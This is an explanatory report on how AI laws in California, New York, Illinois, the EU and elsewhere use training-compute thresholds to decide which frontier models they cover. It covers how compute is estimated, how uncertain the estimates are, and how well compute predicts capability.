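# Who an AI law covers when the answer is unclear: compute thresholds, capability criteria and models developed abroad

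## How an AI law decides whom it covers

The scope of a law is the set of people, things and events to which it applies. A speed limit applies to anyone who drives on the road, but the scope of a law on artificial intelligence (AI) is harder to define. Legislators in several countries want to require developers of the most capable AI models to take steps such as testing for dangerous abilities or reporting accidents, while exempting smaller firms and ordinary software. To do this, they need to define which models and developers the law covers, and what connection these must have to the territory they govern.

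California's SB 53 (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, decides whom it covers by the type of model, the computation used to train it and the developer's revenue. A "foundation model" is trained on broad data, has a general purpose and can be adapted to many tasks. If training took more than 10^26 computing operations, the model is a "frontier model", and whoever trained it, or has begun to, is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year is also a "large frontier developer". Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about a new model by the time of release and report serious safety incidents. Only large frontier developers must also write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from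 smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future, and that it may then need to legislate again.

An unclear description of whom a law covers harms both companies and the public. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper on the website of the Institute for Law & AI, a company that cannot tell whether a rule applies to it may spend money on duties it does not have, or neglect duties it does have and face punishment. The public then pays for more enforcement and lawsuits, and gets less protection.

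### What compute is and why lawmakers count it

The AI models these laws address are very large sets of numbers, called parameters. To train a model, a developer repeatedly runs data through it and adjusts the parameters to improve its output. This process consists of arithmetic steps that can be counted. A single step on numbers with a decimal point is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, including any later training the law counts. Chip speed is a separate quantity, measured in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, compares the amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled.

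The laws state their figures as powers of ten. 10^26 is a one followed by 26 zeros, which is ten times 10^25 and a thousand times 10^23. A developer with ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second without pause, would complete a training run of 10^23 operations in under three hours, one of 10^25 in about twelve days, and one of 10^26 in nearly four months.

There is no agreed standard for what counts as training compute. Most estimates, according to the same article, cover only the final run of pre-training, the long stage in which a model learns from a large, broad body of data. The EU AI Act counts more, including fine-tuning (further training on narrower material) and the production of artificial training data. California's law counts the original run plus fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and other material modifications. Inference, the computing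 a finished model uses to answer users, is not counted, although for a popular model it can exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude.

Lawmakers have practical reasons to use a compute threshold, meaning an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or presumption applies. Models trained with more compute are generally more capable, so training compute gives some indication of what a model might do. A developer can estimate it before training begins, and so can know early whether it will have duties. High training compute is also expensive, so a threshold can exclude universities and small companies without naming them. When California's legislature debated an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024, a training run above 10^26 operations cost more than $100 million. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*,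 counted only a handful of models above that level and cited projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

A law can instead use a capability criterion, which tests what a model can do. The European Commission, which enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models, decided that a precise list of required capabilities was not feasible because these models vary too much. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), it chose compute because a single number reflects both the size of a model and the amount of data used to train it, and because developers can estimate that number fairly easily. The Commission still called compute an imperfect proxy. A compute threshold uses compute to estimate capability and capability to estimate risk, so it can fail to identify the models that pose the most risk, especially as better algorithms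 get more out of the same number of operations. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Gavin Newsom had requested, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) judged thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and advised policymakers to keep the ability to replace the metric as well as the figure.

### The thresholds now in use

The first compute threshold to take effect anywhere was in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023, which placed reporting duties on companies developing "dual-use foundation models". The order defined that phrase in two ways. The longer definition was based on abilities, and covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. The shorter definition, which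 was to apply until the Department of Commerce wrote its own technical conditions, covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order on taking office in January 2025.

California kept the stopgap figure of 10^26 in both SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, and SB 53. New York's legislature then amended its *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* so that most of it matches SB 53, as the law firm Cooley described in *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Illinois followed the same approach in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). All three states define a frontier model in nearly identical words.

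Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan wrote the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in Congress whose threshold is again 10^26, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office. Her office told Saxena, for *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), that the bill would "federalize" the three state laws. It was still a bill at the start of December 2026, and Lau, Frame and colleagues, in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), relayed a Politico report that Trahan was reworking the text and might go ahead without Obernolte.

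The EU uses lower thresholds and has two tiers. The lower tier covers general-purpose AI models, which the Act defines as models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The higher tier covers general-purpose models with systemic risk. South Korea's AI Basic Act leaves its threshold to a decree, and a Chinese draft catalogue would use compute to control exports.

| Instrument | Threshold | Status in December 2026 | Territorial link |
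|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose AI models | 10^23 FLOP, as an indication only | Duties apply since 2 August 2025; full enforcement powers due from 2 August 2026 | Placing the model on the EU market |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP, as a presumption | Same dates | Same link |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | In force since 1 January 2026 | None in the definitions |
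| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Signed in final form; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Model developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 operations | Signed; most duties start 1 January 2027, safety frameworks and audits 1 January 2028 | None in the definitions; large developers active in Illinois must file a disclosure statement |
| FRONTIER Act (US federal) | 10^26 operations | Bill in the House of Representatives | Developer operating in interstate or foreign commerce |
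| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Cumulative training compute, at a level fixed by decree | In force since January 2026 | Effect on the Korean market or on users in Korea |
| China, draft export catalogue | 10^26 operations | Draft | Export from China |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations; 10^23 for mainly biological data | Revoked January 2025 | None in the definition |

The New York dates come from *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Illinois timetable comes from the Illinois Act and the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), and the European dates come from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025).

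### Where doubt comes from

A number in a table like this is often enough to determine whether a law covers a model or its developer. In other cases, neither the available facts nor the text of the law settles the question. This uncertainty can have three different sources.

Sometimes the legal test is clear but the regulator lacks the information to apply it. A law may cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, for example, but a laboratory can release a model that performs about as well as the best ones and publish nothing about its chips or training data. Even a developer can be unsure about its own model. The Commission's guidelines accept estimates within 30 percent, according to the artificialintelligenceact.eu overview. A developer whose best estimate is 9 × 10^24 operations could have a true figure anywhere from about 6 × 10^24 to 12 × 10^24, a range that includes the EU's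 upper threshold of 10^25.

In other cases the facts are known but a legal term is vague. The EU AI Act requires a general-purpose model to display "significant generality" but gives no test for it. The Commission's guidelines provide an indicator of 10^23 FLOP for models that generate language or turn text into images or video, with exceptions in both directions. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that only transcribes speech is not covered, because its range of tasks is narrow, while an unusually versatile model below the threshold is covered. A model that excels at writing and explaining computer code but does little else is harder to classify. The Commission counts code as text, so the model can meet the indicator, but reasonable readers could disagree about whether programming is one task or many. The guidelines cannot settle that disagreement, because they do not bind developers and only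 the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The territorial link can also be unclear. Suppose a laboratory in Asia posts a large model's weights (its trained parameters) on a public website, and a student in Buffalo downloads them. New York's law applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, and "deploy" means making a model available to a third party for use, modification or copying. It is debatable whether the laboratory has deployed the model in New York or only at home. The law firm Crowell & Moring reads the California, New York and Illinois laws as covering any developer whose models people in those states can access, which would include the laboratory. But this is one firm's interpretation, and another firm, DLA Piper (2026), points out that the California and Illinois laws set no minimum level of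 in-state activity, so those two laws provide less text to argue from.

When the doubt is about a missing fact, more evidence resolves it. Evidence about the coding model can't define "significant generality", so a regulator, and perhaps later a court, has to interpret the term. The Buffalo download may need both evidence and interpretation if the laboratory also disputes who had access to the weights and where.

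### Defaults, presumptions and the burden of proof

Some cases stay uncertain for months or permanently, so a legal system needs rules for acting without a settled answer. Lawyers have several such rules, which are easy to confuse.

A default is the answer that a regulator applies to an uncertain case until someone shows otherwise. If the default is that the law applies, the developer has to publish and report from the start, and can stop once it has shown that the law does not apply. If the default is that the law does not apply, the developer has no duties until the regulator makes a case that it does. The EU uses the first default in one situation, when a developer contests its model's classification as systemically risky. The developer keeps its duties while the Commission considers the matter.

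The burden of proof is the duty to persuade the decision-maker, and the side that bears it loses when the evidence is evenly balanced. Suppose a regulator takes the silent laboratory to court. Two equally credible experts estimate the training compute, one at 8 × 10^25 operations and the other at 1.2 × 10^26, and the judge cannot choose between them. The model is outside the law if the regulator bears the burden of proof and inside it if the laboratory does.

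A presumption is a conclusion that the law draws from another fact, usually one that is easier to prove. For example, if someone proves that a letter was properly addressed and mailed, a court may presume that it arrived. The presumption is rebuttable if the other side may still disprove the conclusion, for instance by showing that the letter came back. The EU AI Act's upper threshold creates a rebuttable presumption that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities". The developer may then present evidence that the model lacks them.

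The American thresholds work differently in law. In SB 53, the figure of 10^26 operations is part of the definition of a frontier model and creates no presumption about the model. A developer that proved its model harmless would still be a frontier developer. A highly capable model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations falls outside the definition, whereas the Commission can use other grounds to designate a model below 10^25 as systemically risky.

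The EU's lower threshold has less legal force than either of these. The Commission's working paper had proposed that 10^22 FLOP, together with the ability to generate text or images, should create a rebuttable presumption that a model is general-purpose, which would have left the developer to show that it was not. The final guidelines raised the figure to 10^23 and made it only "an indicative criterion", a change that the law firm Orrick recorded in *EU Commission – Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). The figure now indicates how the Commission is likely to see a model, but each case still has to be assessed individually.

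A presumption also depends on establishing a starting fact. The EU's presumption spares the Commission from proving what a model can do once someone has shown that training took more than 10^25 FLOP. If the amount of compute is unknown, the presumption does not apply, and the outcome depends on the default and on who carries the burden of proof. That burden applies to disputed facts, whereas the meaning of "significant generality", or of deploying a model "in part" in New York, is a question of law, which a court decides for itself even when the arguments on each side are equally good.

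## Counting and estimating training compute

Developers usually calculate training compute from quantities they already record. The annex to the European Commission's guidelines describes two methods. The architecture method uses the model's design and the amount of training data, while the hardware method uses the chips and how long they ran. A developer may use either method, or another that is accurate enough, as long as it documents its assumptions.

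### The architecture method

A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. To process one token, the model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, which makes two operations. Engineers call this a forward pass. In training, a backward pass follows, which works out how to adjust each parameter and takes about twice as many operations. The total is six operations per parameter per token:

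training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The Commission tried the formula on several real models without naming them. One has 3.8 billion parameters and trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Another has 600 million parameters and trained on 36 trillion tokens, which gives 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. Of the two, only the smaller model is above the EU's lower threshold. Repeated tokens count each time they are used in training, so for a model that made 164 passes over 61 billion tokens, the Commission used a figure of about 10 trillion.

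Many large models use a design called mixture of experts, in which the model contains many sub-networks and sends each token to a few of them. The formula uses only the active parameters, which are those that work on a given token. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, reported in *Kimi K2* (2025) that its model had 1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion were active, and that pre-training used 15.5 trillion tokens. Six times 32 billion times 15.5 trillion is about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using the total parameters would give 9.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 31 times too high and would wrongly put the model above the EU's upper threshold.

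A careless reader could make this mistake because the annex defines the parameter term as the total number of parameters. But the Commission offers the formula only for dense models, in which every parameter works on every token. For other designs, its more general rule multiplies the number of passes by the operations in each pass, so only active parameters count. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public database of AI models, also counts only active experts in its *Estimation*.

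The formula also leaves out attention, the operations that compare tokens with one another. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) puts these at about 2 percent of the model's pre-training operations. That share grows with the length of the texts, so a developer training on very long documents may need to count attention separately.

### The hardware method

The other formula needs no information about the model:

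training compute = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

The number of chips and the seconds they ran come from the developer's logs. If the number of chips changed during training, the developer calculates each period separately and adds up the results. A cloud company that rented out the chips also has these figures in its billing records. Peak speed is the most operations per second that a chip can theoretically perform. Manufacturers publish this figure, which depends on how precisely the chip stores each number. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second for Nvidia's H800 chip with 16-bit numbers and 1.513 × 10^15 with 8-bit numbers. Under the annex, an operation counts the same at any precision, but a developer still has to use the peak speed for the precision it trained with.

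Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. They lose time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. They may also repeat some calculations to save memory, and the annex leaves this repeated work out of the count. Only the developer can measure utilisation, so outsiders have to assume a value. Epoch AI gives 30 to 50 percent as typical for large training runs, and the Commission assumed 50 percent in its examples. The Beam developers measured 21 percent when training ran steadily and 18 percent once they included slow periods after restarts. Assuming 40 percent instead of 18 percent would overestimate that run's compute by a factor of 2.2.

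### A worked example

Suppose a developer trains an invented model, Model X, with 300 billion active parameters on 40 trillion tokens. The architecture method gives:

6 × (3 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP

The developer's logs show about 23,000 chips running for 90 days, which is 7,776,000 seconds. Each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, and average utilisation was 40 percent. The hardware method gives:

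23,000 × 7,776,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP

Two calculations from different records agree, so a large error in either is unlikely. Model X's training compute is about seven times the EU's upper threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations and 28 percent below the American threshold of 10^26.

### Which computing counts

Both formulas can give an exact figure for a single training run, but a finished model's abilities usually also depend on other computing. Lawmakers have to decide how much of that computing to count.

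Under the annex, developers count only the compute that directly contributed to changing the model's parameters for the lower EU threshold. For the upper threshold, they count "cumulative" compute, which generally means all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. The Commission gave examples of what counts rather than a complete list because training methods change too quickly.

SB 53 is much shorter. Its text, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, requires the count to include the original training run and the developer's material modifications of "a preceding foundation model". The statute has no express rule for most other kinds of computing.

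| Computing | EU annex, upper threshold | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Original training run | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Counts | No express rule |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | Need not count | No express rule |
| Training a parent model for distillation | Need not count | No express rule |
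| Training a reward model | Need not count | No express rule |
| Experiments that only taught the staff something | Need not count | No express rule |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) | Need not count | No express rule |
| Permitted error in the estimate | 30 percent | None stated |

Fine-tuning is simple to count, because the same formula applies with the fine-tuning tokens in place of the pre-training tokens. Reinforcement learning is harder to count. The model writes many answers, a scoring process rates them, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make good answers more likely. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts one forward pass to write the answers, another for a reference copy of the model to evaluate them, and the usual forward and backward passes to train on them. A forward pass takes two operations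 per parameter per token, so the total is ten, compared with six for ordinary training.

For a model close to a threshold, the difference could decide whether it crosses. Model X is 2.8 × 10^25 operations short of 10^26. It would reach that threshold after about 9 trillion tokens of reinforcement learning if all ten operations count, or nearly 16 trillion if only the six used for training count. The broad EU rule for the upper threshold supports counting all ten. SB 53 refers to computing "for" reinforcement learning, and since a model cannot learn from answers it has not yet written, a court would probably also count the operations used to write them.

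Synthetic data is training material produced by another model or by an earlier version of the same one. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, under the annex it counts the computing for all 100, because it needed all of them to find the ten. The developer need not count the computing used to produce publicly accessible synthetic data, since that data may be indistinguishable from other public text. It is unclear whether California's law counts the computing used to generate synthetic data. "Shall include" does not obviously limit the count to the items listed, so a regulator could argue that a model was "trained using" the computing that produced its data. A developer would reply that the legislature named the stages it had in mind and that generating data is not among them.

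Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the parent, which is often larger. Suppose a developer spends 2 × 10^26 operations on a parent and 5 × 10^24 on a student, including the operations used to generate the parent's outputs. Under the annex, the student's total is 5 × 10^24, half the EU's upper threshold, because the developer need not count the parent's training, even when it owns both models. The student may have gained much of its ability from the larger run, so this rule makes compute a weaker guide to what distilled models can do. But if the rule included the parent's training, a company that distilled a competitor's model would rarely know how much compute to add, and a small student could have a larger total than its parent.

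Moonshot built a later model, Kimi K3, by training nine teacher models and distilling them into one, according to GenAI Assembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. The teachers covered three subject areas at three levels of reasoning effort. The annex exempts the compute used to train them as parent training, but it counts the compute behind any weights that a developer builds into a model. That would include any existing weights that Kimi K3 started from. The total could be different in California. If the teachers began as copies of one base model, a regulator could argue that their training should be counted because it was reinforcement learning applied to "a preceding foundation model".

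An abandoned training run counts if the developer continues from its saved parameters, because the earlier computing helped to make the final model. If the developer starts again with fresh parameters, then under the annex the developer may leave the abandoned run out, because it contributed only through what people learned from it.

Denain and Wu estimated that final training runs took only 9.6 percent of what OpenAI spent on computing for research and development in 2024. Their estimates for the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange, were 22.6 and 12.3 percent. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. These are shares of spending, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so the final runs' share of actual operations is probably higher. Some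 of the computing used to make synthetic data would also count under the EU rule. Even so, much of the computing behind a leading model can fall outside its legal total, and a company that copies methods others have already tested can avoid some of the exploratory work.

### Margins of error

The Commission expects EU developers to estimate the cumulative compute for a large pre-training run before it begins, since they plan their computing in advance. If the estimate reaches 10^25, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the figure to two significant digits (for example, 2.3 × 10^25) and explaining how it made the estimate. If the estimate is lower, the developer monitors its computing during training and afterwards, and notifies the Commission if the total is going to reach the threshold.

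Because of the 30 percent margin, a model with an estimate slightly below 10^25 may be above it, but the guidelines apply the threshold to "the estimated value", not the top of the range. A developer with an honest estimate of 9 × 10^24 therefore has to keep monitoring its total but does not yet have to notify. SB 53 has no margin, so a developer that underestimates in good faith is still a frontier developer if the true figure exceeds 10^26.

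With a 30 percent margin, Model X's training compute is between about 5.0 × 10^25 and 9.4 × 10^25, so its developer can be fairly confident that it is below 10^26. An outsider who has to guess some of the inputs will be less sure.

Suppose the outsider's best estimate is also 7.2 × 10^25, and the outsider is 90 percent confident that it is right to within a factor of two either way. The true figure then probably lies between 3.6 × 10^25 and 1.44 × 10^26. Errors of this kind multiply, so it is reasonable to assume a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the true figure follows a bell curve and the figure is as likely to be double the estimate or more as it is to be half or less. The chance that Model X exceeds 10^26 follows in three steps:

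1. On a bell curve, 90 percent of outcomes lie within 1.645 standard deviations of the middle. A factor of two is 0.693 in natural logarithms, so one standard deviation is 0.693 ÷ 1.645 ≈ 0.421.
2. The threshold is 10^26 ÷ (7.2 × 10^25) ≈ 1.39 times the estimate. The natural logarithm of 1.39 is about 0.329, so the threshold lies 0.329 ÷ 0.421 ≈ 0.78 standard deviations above the middle.
3. About 22 percent of a bell curve lies beyond that point.

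The outsider should therefore put the chance that Model X exceeds 10^26 at about 22 percent. The EU's upper threshold, 10^25, is almost 4.7 standard deviations below the estimate, so the chance that Model X is under it is less than one in 500,000.

The 22 percent figure depends heavily on the assumed error. If the estimate were accurate only to within a factor of three, the chance of exceeding 10^26 would be 31 percent, and with a factor of ten it would be 41 percent. The chance approaches 50 percent as the evidence gets worse, so a high probability of coverage for a model estimated to fall just below a threshold may mostly reflect a lack of information about it.

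### Estimating models from outside

Epoch AI estimates training compute for models worldwide. If a developer has published a model's training compute, Epoch AI records that number. Otherwise it prefers the architecture method, because the hardware method usually requires a guess about utilisation.

Often one input is missing. The model card (a short public description) for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists 2.8 trillion total parameters and 104 billion active ones, but not the number of training tokens. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can count its parameters but cannot tell from them how much text the developer used. A model with 104 billion active parameters reaches 10^25 FLOP at about 16 trillion tokens and 10^26 at about 160 trillion. If Moonshot used 15.5 trillion tokens, as it did for Kimi K2, pre-training took 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's upper threshold, and a slightly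 larger data set would have put it over. The missing number matters much less under American law, because the model would have needed about ten times as much text as its predecessor to reach 10^26.

When a developer discloses neither its data nor its hardware, Epoch AI can estimate a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits a curve relating score to compute, using models whose compute is known. It then uses each curve to find the compute that matches the undisclosed model's score, and takes the median across the benchmarks. To test the method, Epoch AI hid the true figures of known models and tried to recover them. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 percent range of 1.1 to 5. For Qwen-2.5 72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24 and the estimate was 1.5 × 10^25. A regulator relying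 on that estimate would have wrongly placed the model above the EU's upper threshold.

Epoch AI does not use this method for reasoning models, which do extra computing when they answer a question, because their scores may relate differently to training compute. The method also assumes that compute predicts capability, so its estimates cannot be used as evidence that it does.

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models, several of them Chinese, that it believed were trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. It estimated 2.5 × 10^25 for ByteDance's Doubao-pro, 1.2 × 10^25 for an early version of Z.ai's GLM-4 and 1.1 × 10^25 for Huawei's Pangu Ultra, and labeled all three estimates high-precision. Its estimate for GLM-4-Plus, 3.6 × 10^25, was low-precision. It thought another 22 models, from various countries, were probably below that threshold but could not rule out that they had reached it.

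In October 2026, the Chinese models with the most training compute had used roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP, according to Epoch AI figures cited by ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. Epoch AI estimated that no released Chinese model had reached 10^26 FLOP. The 2 × 10^25 figure is lower than the older estimate for GLM-4-Plus, but by less than the average error of estimates based on benchmarks.

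Epoch AI's database labels each record "Confident", "Likely" or "Speculative" to show how uncertain its compute estimate is, and each label stands for a 90 percent range. The table applies these ranges to a model with a best estimate of 2 × 10^25, using the same log-normal calculation as for Model X.

| Epoch AI's label | Error either way | 90 percent range | Chance above 10^25 | Chance above 10^26 |
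|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Factor of 3 | 6.7 × 10^24 to 6 × 10^25 | 85% | 1% |
| Likely | Factor of 10 | 2 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^26 | 69% | 13% |
| Speculative | Factor of 31 | 6.5 × 10^23 to 6.2 × 10^26 | 63% | 22% |

If the compute estimate is good, a leading Chinese model is very probably outside the American definitions. It is probably above the EU's upper threshold, but the 15 percent chance that it is below is too large to ignore. Neither question has a clear answer if the estimate is speculative.

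Epoch AI's total also differs from the legal ones. Its main compute figure includes pre-training and the training of any existing model that the developer built on, but Epoch AI records fine-tuning separately. The EU's cumulative total includes fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data, so it will often be higher for the same model. A model that Epoch AI puts slightly below 10^25 could be above it under the annex, even if every number in the estimate is correct.

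### Reliance on developers' own figures

Regulators can ask for better information than Epoch AI has. According to the European Commission's answers to common questions, EU developers must keep technical documentation that covers their computing resources and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. But developers produce this documentation themselves. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) compared the EU Act, the revoked US executive order and Britain's voluntary testing programme, and found that all three relied on self-reported compute. None had an independent technical way to check the reported amount or detect undisclosed training runs.

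Cloud companies' billing records are the easiest outside check, and Ansari rates them as usable now. They do not cover developers that own their chips, and one provider's records do not show what a customer rented elsewhere. Even complete records can leave the compute total open to dispute. Model X's 23,000 chips ran for about 50 million chip-hours. If its developer reported only 4 × 10^25 FLOP, the records would fit that figure at 22 percent utilisation, slightly better than the Beam developers achieved. A regulator would need the developer's own measurements of utilisation, or its parameter and token counts, to show that the true figure was 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

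A chip that counted its own operations would remove the need to estimate utilisation. Nvidia's H100 chips already have counters that track operations, but engineers designed them to find faults. Ansari considers them weak protection against a developer that wants to cheat, because the developer can access them through the chip's built-in software. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread enough to be useful.

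## How well training compute tracks capability

An exact count of training compute helps a regulator only if compute predicts what a model can do. Researchers were already arguing about whether it does in 2024, when only a few models had passed the EU's upper threshold of 10^25 operations and no developer had officially reported one above 10^26.

### The dispute in 2024

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that compute is the best available way to choose which models deserve a closer look. The argument relies on scaling laws, which are measured relationships between training compute and a model's loss (its error when it predicts text or other data). Loss falls as compute rises, and models with lower loss usually do better at useful tasks. More capable models can also do more harm if people misuse them or depend on them too much. Each of these relationships has exceptions,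 so Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy for risk". They still prefer it to other measures because developers can estimate it early and outsiders can check it. They also think it is hard to cheat, since a developer that uses less compute with the same methods gets a weaker model.

Because training compute is a crude measure, Heim and Koessler wanted it to trigger mainly notification and testing, plus a few precautions that a developer could later drop. Any costlier safety measures required of the developer would then depend on the test results.

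*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) called the existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". On one public leaderboard, the best scores from models with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 percent to 77 percent in two years. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat BLOOM, with 176 billion. Hooker added that no government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26, and that researchers had been poor at predicting which abilities appear at which scale. Hooker led a research group at Cohere, the company that built Aya 23. Cohere made the same argument to policymakers in *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024).

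The leaderboard evidence is weaker than it looks because it compares models by parameter count, and training a small model on a lot of text can take more compute than training a large one on little text.

Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker's essay lacked nuance about what thresholds are for. They also predicted that improvements made after pre-training would be gradual and unlikely to make a model as capable as others pre-trained with orders of magnitude more compute.

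### More capability from the same compute

Better algorithms and cleaner data let developers reach a given level of ability with fewer operations. Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this scale, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 scored 158.6 eight months later. The table shows ten models for which Epoch AI has estimated both compute and capability.

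| Model | Release | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Epoch AI's label for the compute estimate | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI, US) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | Speculative | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI, US) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | Speculative | 150.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic, US) | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | Likely | 141.8 |
| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba, China) | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10^25 | Speculative | 144.2 |
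| DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek, China) | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10^24 | Likely | 149.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI, China) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | Likely | 148.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI, US) | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | Confident | 140.6 |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba, China) | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10^24 | Likely | 145.0 |
| GLM-4.7 (Z.ai, China) | December 2025 | 4.4 × 10^24 | Likely | 143.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (DeepSeek, China) | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | Likely | 146.6 |

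DeepSeek V3.2 came out about nine months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet and scored almost five points higher, with roughly an eighth of the estimated compute. DeepSeek V4 Pro came out about eight months after GPT-5 and matched it with about a seventh of the compute. Much of the difference in compute looks like ordinary progress over time, which Heim and Koessler had expected to gradually weaken any fixed threshold.

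Grok 4 and Qwen3-235B came out in the same month, so their release dates can't explain the difference between them. By these estimates, Grok 4 used about 100 times as much compute but scored only two points higher, which is well within the scores' margin of error. Grok 4's compute figure is speculative, so the true ratio could be far smaller. But even at the bottom of Epoch AI's range, about 1.6 × 10^25, Grok 4 would have used more than three times the best estimate for Qwen3-235B.

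### Reasoning training

In 2025, Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter described three problems with compute thresholds, one of which is that some operations improve a model much more than others. Their main example is reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 48 percent of the questions correctly on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and a later model, o1, answered 77 percent. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the score rose from 50 to 95 percent. Epoch AI thinks o1 was probably GPT-4o with reasoning training that took less than 10 percent as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training. It estimates that using the same compute for more pre-training would have changed the scores very little.

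That comparison overstates the effect of training alone, since o1 also used more compute each time it answered. OpenAI has not confirmed which model o1 was built on. DeepSeek's R1-Zero gives a cleaner measurement. It solved 10 percent of the problems from a 2024 mathematics competition when its reinforcement learning began and 71 percent after 8,000 steps. The reinforcement learning used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training.

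Some laws count the compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but they give every operation the same weight. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and uses 10 percent more for reasoning training. The total is 9.9 × 10^25, still under the American threshold, although the reasoning training may have improved the model as much as such training improved GPT-4o.

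Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute, partly because fine-tuning usually took around 1 percent as much compute and rarely more than 14 percent. That reason no longer holds. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute was growing four- or fivefold a year.

### Computing and tools used after training

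A finished model can also do better if it thinks longer, makes several attempts or uses tools such as a web browser. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that enough computing at this stage could bring a model trained below a threshold up to the level of models above it. A model eventually stops benefiting, though, and one as capable as GPT-4 might get no benefit from most of a 100,000-fold increase. If a threshold included this computing, whether a model crossed it would depend on how each customer used the model, which the developer can't know when training ends.

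Both sides of the 2024 dispute cited research that put the gain from various improvements after pre-training at the equivalent of 5 to 20 times more training compute. At the top of that range, an improved model trained with 10^25 operations would perform like an unimproved model trained with 2 × 10^26. Heim and Koessler did not expect the order of models by capability to change much, because developers can apply the same improvements to larger models too. But a legal threshold is fixed, so a model below it can still gain abilities that the threshold was supposed to indicate.

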